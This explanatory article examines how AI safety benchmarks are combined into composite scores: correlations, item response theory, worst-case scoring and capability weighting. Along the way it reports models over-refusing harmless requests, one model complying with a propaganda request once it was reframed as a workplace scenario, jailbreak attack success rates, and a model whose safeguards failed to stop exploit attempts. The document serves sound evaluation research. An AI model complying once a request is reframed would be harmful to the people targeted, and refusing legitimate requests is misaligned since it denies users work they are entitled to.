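| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusal and compliance rates from five evaluations | Mean weighted toward refusals | Less than half | On a second axis | Bias, deception and privacy, and how safe an open-weight model is behind a filter |

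## What statistics across many models show

A total such as HELM Safety's is easiest to interpret if models that do well on one component also do well on the others, because readers can then infer the component scores from the total. Researchers check this with correlations, which range from −1 (one score falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the two rise together).

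When an evaluator puts two components on the same scale and averages them with equal weights, the average correlates with each component at √((1 + r) / 2), where r is the correlation between the two. For r = 0.9 that is 0.97, so the average is a good substitute for either component. For uncorrelated components it is 0.71. For r = −0.7 it is 0.39, so the average is a weak predictor of either component.

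Adding scores together can be legitimate even when they are weakly correlated. Few athletes excel at both sprinting and shot put, but the decathlon adds up points for both because its organizers decided to reward all-rounders. The total depends on the organizers' priorities, though, and doesn't measure a single quality.

### Item response theory from scratch

A plain pass rate treats all test questions alike. A harmful request that almost every model refuses counts as much as one that separates careful models from careless ones. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates how hard each question (or item) is and how well it separates the test-takers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model gets credit for an item is

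P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's *ability*, b is the item's *difficulty*, and a is its *discrimination*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. On an item of difficulty 0, two models with abilities of 1 and −1 have chances of 62% and 38% if the discrimination is 0.5, so the item does little to distinguish them. If the discrimination is 2, their chances are 88% and 12%.

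"Ability" is a technical term here, and high ability isn't necessarily good. On a test of harmful requests, a high-ability model refuses readily, whether its reasons are good or bad.

To fit the formula, a researcher records which model got credit for which item, and an algorithm finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* for 192 chat models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. A pool of 192 is small compared with the thousands who often take a school exam, and an item that happens to split so small a pool perfectly gets an implausibly high discrimination. The researchers therefore included in the fit an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. To check the effect, they fitted the formula separately to two halves of the pool. The 25 most discriminating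 HarmBench items from one half kept 76% of their discrimination in the other half, compared with 38% without the assumption.

### Eight benchmarks, at least two dimensions

The researchers fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, giving every model one ability for each of the eight benchmarks. They had a valid score on every item for 134 models. They used *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations. If all eight benchmarks measured a single trait called "safety", a model with high ability on one would tend to have high ability on the rest.

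One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit where a close fit is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows which benchmarks belong to each of the three factors. The item counts exclude items on which all the models performed the same.

| Factor | Benchmark | What earns credit | Items | How replies were scored |
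|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | AI judge trained for the task |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | 1,318 | AI judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 817 | Text-similarity model |
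| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Search for set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Safe handling of health requests | 200 | Search for set phrases |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so an average of the two would correlate with each at 0.97. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with the ability to answer OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts, so an average of either one with OR-Bench-Hard would correlate with its two parts at only 0.34 to 0.41. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm is moderately related to it (0.65).

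The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence for more than one. One measure of fit passed its usual threshold only with three factors, but the measure of misfit never indicated a close fit. When the researchers analyzed all the items at once instead of using the eight separate abilities, two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalizes complexity. The researchers consider only the finding of at least two factors to be firm.

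The factor names may also mislead. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, falls under truthfulness. The three groups match the three ways of scoring shown in the last column of the table: general AI judges or judges trained for the task, smaller scoring models, and phrase searches. Some of the structure may therefore come from the scoring rather than the models' behavior.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

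Other researchers, using different prompts and judges, have also found a conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the scoring method is less likely to be the cause.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed models' replies to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The strongest pattern in the replies accounted for more than seven times as much variation as the next strongest, so a model that refused requests involving one kind of harm usually refused the others. This suggests that averaging results across many kinds of harmful request gives a reasonable summary of how readily a model refuses. A single score works less well when it also includes other kinds of test.

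### Two objections to a plain average

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to an unweighted average of such benchmarks because it gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure, and because it hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Both problems appear in a plain average of the eight benchmarks. Five of them give credit for refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is a dedicated test of over-refusal. If a developer makes a model stricter and it gains 5 points on each of the five, its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard can rise by almost 25 points before the average falls. Nobody chose this weighting, which follows from how many benchmarks researchers happened to write on each subject.

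Adding an instruction can be enough to make a model stricter. In one of the study's experiments, system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models' ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69. On an item with a discrimination of 1, an increase of that size raises a 50% chance of credit to 84%.

The eight abilities have an average pairwise correlation of only 0.10. If all eight are on the same scale, their equally weighted average would correlate with each ability at about 0.46 on average. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard alone, the average pairwise correlation is −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scoring, so that refusing harmless prompts earns points, raises this average to 0.78.

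Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that more refusals earn a higher score, makes the combined score statistically coherent, and 25 well-chosen items are enough to reproduce its ranking of the models almost perfectly. But the combined score then measures strictness, and a model that refused everything would come first. An evaluator who wants to measure quality has to score OR-Bench-Hard so that fewer refusals are better, and accept that models that do well on one part of the total tend to do worse on another. The correlations between the parts don't determine how much weight each part should get.

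### Equal scores, different answers

Even eight separate scores can hide large differences between models. The 134 models form 8,911 pairs, and in 99.5% of these a 40-item test could tell the two models apart on at least one benchmark. In the other 41 pairs, the models matched on all eight abilities but got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Of these 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, and 17 were models from different companies.

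Some of these differences are due to chance. When the researchers put the same questions to the same model again, its results changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. If the other six benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, chance accounts for roughly 320 differences across all eight benchmarks. That leaves about 700 differences between a typical pair of models, so two models with the same profile can still respond differently to many individual requests. A company that cares about one kind of request has to look at results for that kind.

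The study's sample of 134 models is small by the standards of human testing, and the models aren't independent of one another, since 36 of the original 192 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers also point out that their analysis doesn't show whether any of these benchmarks predicts how safe a model is in actual use.

### Do safer models still over-refuse more?

The best-known evidence of a trade-off across models comes from Cui and colleagues, who in 2024 tested 32 models from eight families on 600 harmful prompts and on their set of about 1,000 hard but harmless ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude models refused the most of both, and Mistral models accepted most of both. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo over-refused less than earlier ones but also refused fewer harmful prompts.

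The choice of prompts may have raised that correlation. The comparison included the models whose refusals determined which prompts went into the harmless set, so those models' over-refusal rates were high partly because of how the set was built. Cui and colleagues also found that newer models usually over-refused less than their predecessors, so the trade-off may have weakened.

The link between safety and over-refusal is still clear in two studies from 2026. The item response theory study, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4, found correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between strictness on harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Strictness therefore accounts statistically for about half of the variation in answering harmless requests (45% to 59%). *SSP-Bench*, which used newly generated prompts and included Gemini 3, found a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety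 scores and over-refusal rates. Over-refusal in that test depended strongly on the subject, with models refusing on average 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas seems to contradict all this. They collected more than 7 million replies from 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks and had two AI judges label each reply. They report a correlation of −0.032 between the over-refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers. They conclude that how often a model refuses harmless prompts is essentially no guide to how it handles harmful ones. They argue that safety has two dimensions and that any single number loses critical information.

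The published OR-Bench results reproduce the correlation of −0.032 if Llama-3.3-70B, which also served as a judge, is left out. That correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both measures and is far from all the others. Without Airavata, the correlation is −0.40. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is −0.31 with Airavata included. A negative correlation means that models that over-refused more tended to give fewer harmful answers. This is the trade-off that Cui and colleagues found, but it is much weaker here. With about 20 models, neither −0.40 nor −0.31 is clearly different from zero.

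| Study | Models | What it compared with over-refusal | Strength of the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | Refusing harmful prompts | 0.89 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Refusing harmful prompts | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| *SSP-Bench* | Newer models | Safety score | 0.84 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, as published | 21 | Avoiding harmful answers | 0.03 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, by rank | 21 | Avoiding harmful answers | 0.31 |
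| Al Hasan and Biswas, without Airavata | 20 | Avoiding harmful answers | 0.40 |

The remaining gap has at least two likely causes. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and a general tendency to refuse raises both counts. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, so a model could do well by answering a harmful prompt safely. Qwen-2.5-32B gave no harmful answers on OR-Bench and refused only 0.17% of the harmless prompts.

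The count of harmful answers is also unreliable. Across models and benchmarks, the over-refusal rates measured by the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found harmful answers in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other measures. If we treat 0.356 as the reliability of the harmful-answer rate, even a perfect trade-off between safety and over-refusal would produce a correlation of only about 0.6.

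The choice of over-refusal test can change the results too. Airavata refused only 1.56% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In *SSP-Bench*, the ranking of models on the new prompts agreed well with their ranking on OR-Bench (0.78) but had a weak negative correlation with their ranking on XSTest. An index that relies on XSTest alone for over-refusal, as HELM Safety does, might therefore rank models quite differently from one that uses OR-Bench.

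Even an over-refusal rate from a single benchmark averages different kinds of prompts. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the harmful prompts overall but to 9.0% of those about mental disability.

Stricter models still tend to over-refuse more, though newer models over-refuse less and some do so very little. This pattern comes from comparing models across developers, so it doesn't show how over-refusal changes as a single model is made stricter.

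### When a safety test measures capability

Adding a capability score to a composite creates another problem if the safety tests already reward capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often safety tests do this. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first needed a single capability score, which they calculated as follows:

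1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, such as MMLU and GSM8K.
2. They rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variance.
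4. Each model's value on that component became its capability score.

They then adjusted every safety benchmark's scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score. They called correlations below 0.40 low. For comparison, the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
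|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Machiavelli | Acting ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
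| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks examined correlated closely with capability, and intuition did not reliably predict which ones. For example, scores on BBQ, the social-bias test in HELM Safety, had a correlation with capability of 0.77 when the text contained the answer, but −0.37 when the text left the answer open and the model should have said so.

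Suppose a composite gives half the weight to TruthfulQA, as the safety component, and half to the capability score. By the formula at the start of this section, the total correlates with capability at about 0.95. The composite ranks the models almost as capability alone would, because it in effect counts capability twice. The correlation falls to 0.59 with resistance to human jailbreaks as the safety component, and to 0.25 with the WMDP biology score. In that last case, capability and safety nearly cancel out, so most models end up with similar totals.

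Libra-Leaderboard includes TruthfulQA in its safety score and then adds capability. Including TruthfulQA has little effect because it is only one of 57 tasks. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the paper's researchers worked, keeps capability out of its Risk Index. Two of the index's tests, Machiavelli and miscalibration, cover areas where Ren and colleagues found no strong positive link with capability.

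A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because people have good reason to want truthful models, whatever makes them truthful. But Ren and colleagues object that scores on such a benchmark improve anyway as developers build larger models, so a higher score is weak evidence of progress on safety in particular. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exact figures have probably changed since.

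Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated this analysis for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured knowledge with MMLU and GPQA. How closely safety scores tracked capability depended on the metric as well as the benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behavior was unsafe. Models' F1 scores on this test had a correlation of 0.76 with their MMLU scores, but the share of harmless records they correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

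F1 also rewarded calling records unsafe indiscriminately. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690. It would beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The agent benchmarks mostly differed on which models were safest, with a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe, the lowest share of any model.

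Correlations across a small pool of models can mislead. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between safety on AgentHarm and clearing harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the larger pool was unstable, since leaving out a single company gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on the company. Similar caution applies to the 21 models in the audit and the 26 in *Safetywashing*.

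A correlation can also reflect differences between the groups that are pooled together. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU went with lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The models and languages with higher MMLU scores were also safer overall, but a model wasn't noticeably safer in the languages where it scored higher than those averages would predict.

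### One component counted twice, another hardly at all

The composite in Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, shows how easily a component can be counted twice. Pal gave twelve models 400 plain harmful requests and then the same number wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. An appendix combines four sub-scores for "readers who want one number":

- the attack success rate with the jailbreak prompts
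- the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer
- the rise in attack success from the plain to the wrapped requests
- the gap in attack success between requests about cybercrime and requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons

Pal rescaled each sub-score by min-max and took the geometric mean. The attack success rate and the rise correlate at 0.996 because the rise is the attack success rate minus the rate for plain requests, which was low for every model. Pal says that the composite counts attack success twice and offers it only as a description.

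In Pal's results, the share of unclear replies also correlates with attack success, at 0.95. Three of the four sub-scores therefore rank the models in nearly the same way, and together they make up three quarters of the stated weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 100 and the smallest Qwen model's score of 0 mostly reflect one repeated result rather than agreement among four separate tests.

A component that barely varies across models can have little effect on differences in their combined scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiles public results for ten models on seven indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability ranges only from 0.86 to 0.92, while robustness against an attacker with 100 attempts ranges from 0.15 to 0.52. In a plain average of these two, the differences between models would therefore come mostly from robustness.

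The resulting order is almost the same as for robustness alone. Llama 4 comes first with 0.705, ahead of Mistral Large 3 with 0.68 and GPT-5.3 with 0.66, although GPT-5.3 has the highest capability score. Capability changes the order only by breaking a tie between Grok 4 and Qwen 3.5 and swapping the last two models. GPT-5.3 moves to first place under min-max rescaling.

Neither order is very reliable, because 13 of the panel's 70 values are estimates, including five of the ten capability scores. A separate table of the figures' sources lists eight of the ten values for 100-attempt robustness as indirect estimates, so the indicator that decides the plain average also has the least direct evidence behind it. Ulurmak and Kurban don't use the panel to rank models, and recommend reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately.

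## What changes when the same results are scored by other rules

In the last of those examples, min-max rescaling alone moved GPT-5.3 from third place to first. Other researchers have run larger checks of this kind. They keep the models' answers, change only the scoring rule, and see which conclusions still hold.

The most detailed case is the Systemic Risk Index, which the research group EuroSafeAI published in September 2026. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes how it works. The results appear on a dashboard where readers can switch between scoring rules.

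### How the Systemic Risk Index tests a model

The index scores 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. It groups the items under the four risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts first: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

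A model may have seen public test prompts during training and learned to refuse those exact words. Emmerson and colleagues therefore use the original wording only for comparison. The score comes from five altered versions of each item:

- *Paraphrase*: another AI model rewrites the request in different words.
- *Register*: it makes a formal request casual, or a casual one formal.
- *Reframing*: a template turns the request into a question such as "How would one do this?"
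- *Reconsideration*: after the model has replied, the user asks whether it is sure and tells it to think again.
- *Scenario*: the request appears inside a simulated deployment, with a long system prompt, invented documents and a user who has a job to do.

In one example, Llama 4 Maverick refused the original prompt, which asks for an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. In the scenario version, a strategist at a consulting firm attaches notes from a confidential meeting and asks for the same thing. The model began to lay out a system architecture.

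Some benchmarks have fixed answers. For the rest, two AI judges score each reply separately.

On the dashboard, a company's total is the plain average of its four category scores. Loss of control has only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions, so that benchmark gets 25% of the weight. Harmful manipulation has eleven benchmarks, which get about 2.3% each. Although the four categories are weighted equally, companies differ much less on manipulation than on weapons, so the effective weights are about 33% for weapons, 30% for cyber offense, 22% for loss of control and 15% for manipulation.

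### Average or worst case

The average rule takes the mean of a model's result on the four rewordings and its result on the scenarios. Under worst-case aggregation, each item gets its lowest score across the five versions, and the index averages these scores. If the benchmark scores replies as pass or fail, a model that refuses four versions of a request and complies with one gets no credit for that item.

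All 18 models score 14.8 to 36.6 points lower under the second rule. The table shows eight of them, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Rewordings | Scenarios | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 (1) | 73.2 (1) | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 (2) | 73.1 (2) | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 (4) | 65.4 (5) | 18.4 |
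| GPT-oss-120b | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 (5) | 65.9 (4) | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 (11) | 35.8 (13) | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 (13) | 49.3 (12) | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 (16) | 30.8 (16) | 29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 (18) | 16.2 (18) | 28.6 |

The models rank in almost the same order under both rules. Three pairs of neighbors swap places, and Llama 3.1 8B drops from 11th to 13th. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.99. A reader who only wants to know which models are safer would learn almost the same thing from either rule.

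The gaps between models' scores change far more. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash are 0.1 points apart when scored by the average and 13.5 points apart when scored by the worst case. Judging by the dashboard's grade bands, Llama's overall grade would drop from a B to a D+.

Two models with equal averages can have very different worst-case scores. Suppose each model answers ten items in five versions and gives ten harmful replies out of 50. The first model fails two items in all five versions, and the second fails every item in exactly one version. If all versions count equally, both score 80. If only the worst version of each item counts, the first still scores 80 and the second scores 0. The worst-case score therefore depends on how widely a model's failures are spread across items as well as how many there are. Llama's failures seem to be spread over many more items than Qwen's.

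Part of Llama's drop in rank comes from the weights in the average rule, which counts the scenario as much as the four rewordings together. Qwen did much worse in scenarios. If all five versions had equal weight, Llama would rank 13th on average too, 4.6 points behind Qwen.

The scenarios also changed models' scores in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87.0 on the original prompts to 93.2 in the scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 to 51.5. An index that used only the original prompts would have understated the gap between them by more than half.

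### What the worst case exaggerates

Counting the worst reply makes sense when the request is for a weapon or a cyberattack, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask five times in five ways and needs only one success. The argument is weaker for other items in the index, such as a question about who a country's role models are. An ordinary user asks that once and gets a typical answer.

The minimum also depends on how many versions the evaluator writes. If a model responds safely 95% of the time and its failures are independent of one another, its worst-case score is 0.95 raised to the number of versions. That gives 77 out of 100 with five versions, 60 with ten and 36 with twenty. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same number of versions.

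Some items are hard for a model however they are worded, so its failures across wordings are correlated. If failures were independent, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score about 53 in the worst case and Llama 3.1 8B about 20. Their actual worst-case scores are 73 and 36.

Judges' mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose a model always responds safely, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of replies as harmful. The model's average score is 98, but its worst-case score over five versions of each item is about 90. Mistakes in the model's favor don't offset this, because a model that fails three versions of an item passes it only if the judge misses all three failures.

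Emmerson and colleagues compared their AI judges with two people on about 95 replies, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with the people at 0.78 and 0.79, and the people agreed with each other at 0.82. The AI judges are therefore about as consistent as human ones, but taking the lowest score from five replies magnifies even that much disagreement. On manipulation, one judge's agreement with the people was only 0.66.

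Rewording a request can also change what it tests. A person who compared 96 altered items with their originals found that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and changes of register did. If such changes occur at random, about 42% of all items, and 75% of the manipulation items, have at least one version that tests something else. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single rater and eight pairs per type of change and category. A version that tests something else doesn't always score lower than the others, but when it does, its score is the one used under the worst-case rule.

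All of this affects the scores more than the models' ranking, because every model was tested on the same versions and scored by the same judges. The results are good evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 is safer on these tests than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but weaker evidence that Haiku behaves safely on about 73% of items however they are worded.

### Adding the test that the index leaves out

The dashboard shows one test of over-refusal, a set of legitimate security questions that a model should answer. Emmerson and colleagues mark it as diagnostic and leave it out of the grade because it doesn't measure the risk in question. They acknowledge that, as a result, a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offense.

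The published scores let anyone add the test back. The last column gives it half of the weight.

| Company | Published total | Legitimate security questions | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 54.6 | 64.1 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 76.9 | 68.3 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 75.8 | 67.6 |
| Google | 50.9 | 76.3 | 63.6 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 85.0 | 66.7 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 88.8 | 61.4 |
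| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 90.6 | 61.1 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 98.8 | 58.4 |

The two measures rank the companies in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.95. Anthropic stays first until the over-refusal test has about 34% of the weight. When the test has half the weight, Anthropic is fifth, xAI is first, and the gap between first and last shrinks from 56 points to 10.

Few people would give half the weight in an index of catastrophic risks to one test about one subject. The totals also appear to be worst-case scores. If the same rule applies to the security questions, a company loses credit for a question even when its model refuses only one version of it, which makes over-refusal look more common than a typical user would find it. The calculation still shows how much of the published ranking depends on leaving out a test that the researchers had already run.

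### Does capability make a model better or worse?

Libra-Leaderboard adds capability to a model's total, whereas the Systemic Risk Index lets readers subtract it. A slider on the dashboard sets the weight w in the formula

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score and c is the model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. This is a weighted geometric mean of safety and *lack* of capability. At w = 0 only safety counts. At w = 1 only weakness counts, and the least capable model comes first.

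Take two models that both have a safety score of 80. One has a capability score of 30 and the other 65.

| Rule | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 80 | 80 |
| Systemic Risk Index formula, w = 0.3 | 76.9 | 62.4 |
| Plain average of safety and capability | 55.0 | 72.5 |

Both rules use the same two measurements, but each puts a different model well ahead because the rules suit different purposes. A company choosing a model for its staff wants one that is safe and does good work, so it can use the plain average, which favors the stronger model. A regulator deciding which model to inspect first wants to find the one that could do the most harm if something went wrong. That is also the stronger model, so the other rule gives it the lower score.

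*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* plots the regulator's version as a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most models on it are reasoning models, which are far more capable than other models but about equally safe. The most capable model is on this frontier and also on the ordinary one, which buyers use to find capable, safe models. A headline that a model is "on the frontier" could therefore refer to either one, as praise or as a warning.

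The Systemic Risk Index formula has some odd effects, even for a regulator. At w = 0.3, the stronger model in the example can't catch up with the weaker one by becoming safer, since even a safety score of 100 would give it only 73.0. Each added point of capability also lowers the index more as a model becomes more capable. For a model with a safety score of 80, one more point of capability lowers the index as much as losing half a point of safety if c is 30, about one point if c is 65, and 3.4 points if c is 90. A model with a capability score of 100 would get zero at any weight above zero, however safe it was.

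Emmerson and colleagues took c from version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. If Artificial Analysis replaces the index's tests with harder ones and a model's score drops from 65 to 50, the model counts as less dangerous under the formula, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

If capability matters because it makes harmful answers worse, a more natural formula would multiply capability by the share of *unsafe* behavior: (100 − s) × c / 100. This gives the weaker model a risk of 6 and the stronger one a risk of 13. A perfectly safe model has a risk of zero, however capable it is. The formula suits a hosted model, whose refusals stay in place. Once an attacker has removed the refusals from a downloaded model, its risk depends mostly on its capability, which supports a high w.

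Neither formula gives credit for answering harmless requests. When s is the refusal rate and w = 0.3, the invented model D, which refuses everything in the safety test, ranks first with 61.7. A scores 60.8, B 58.9 and C 35.0.

Evaluators can also report capability and safety separately, so they don't have to decide whether capability should raise or lower a combined score. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study in a European Commission collection, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that uses capability thresholds together with safety benchmarks.

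### A developer that wanted a lower score

In October 2026, shortly before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts.

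Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without the cuts to its hacking skills, but the released version scored lower.

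Removing the material took away only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3%. The released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, had published British and American government tests in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Removing a skill matters more when refusals are weak, and the developer can't take back the weights once people have downloaded them.

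Many composites would miss this change or count it the wrong way. A refusal rate might not move, because the model can be less able to help but just as willing. A capability score that included the hacking test would fall, and so would any combined score that counts higher capability as better. The Systemic Risk Index would reward the change only if the change lowered the Intelligence Index, which mainly tests ordinary work, and Moonshot AI wanted to avoid that drop. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

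For this model, the developer treated coding skill as a merit and hacking skill as a risk. A single capability score can't do both, because it counts all capability either for the model or against it. Whether hacking skill should lower the score is also debatable, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them. Moonshot itself says that open models can help more organizations check their own software.

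### When experts pick the better answer

A vote for the better of two answers is also a kind of composite score. The voter weighs safety, accuracy, clarity and other qualities, but reports only the winner. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) could examine what was behind such votes because clinicians had also rated many of the same answers on separate criteria.

More than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes between pairs of answers to medical questions, without knowing which of 13 models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, and a rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure. The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength that best explains its wins and losses. Here are six of the models:

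| Model | Place by preference | Harmlessness failures (%) | Accuracy failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7 | 35.4 |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the clinicians' favorite model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for a more conservative model. A list of preference scores would hide this large difference. But the more conservative model came second, and the third-placed model had the fewest harmlessness failures, so the clinicians didn't generally prefer dangerous answers. Across the 12 models with published results, preference rank and harmlessness failure rate are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.07. Without GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation is 0.38, so safer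 models tended to rank somewhat higher. A figure in the paper shows a much stronger correlation of −0.64, but calculating it from the published table does not give that value.

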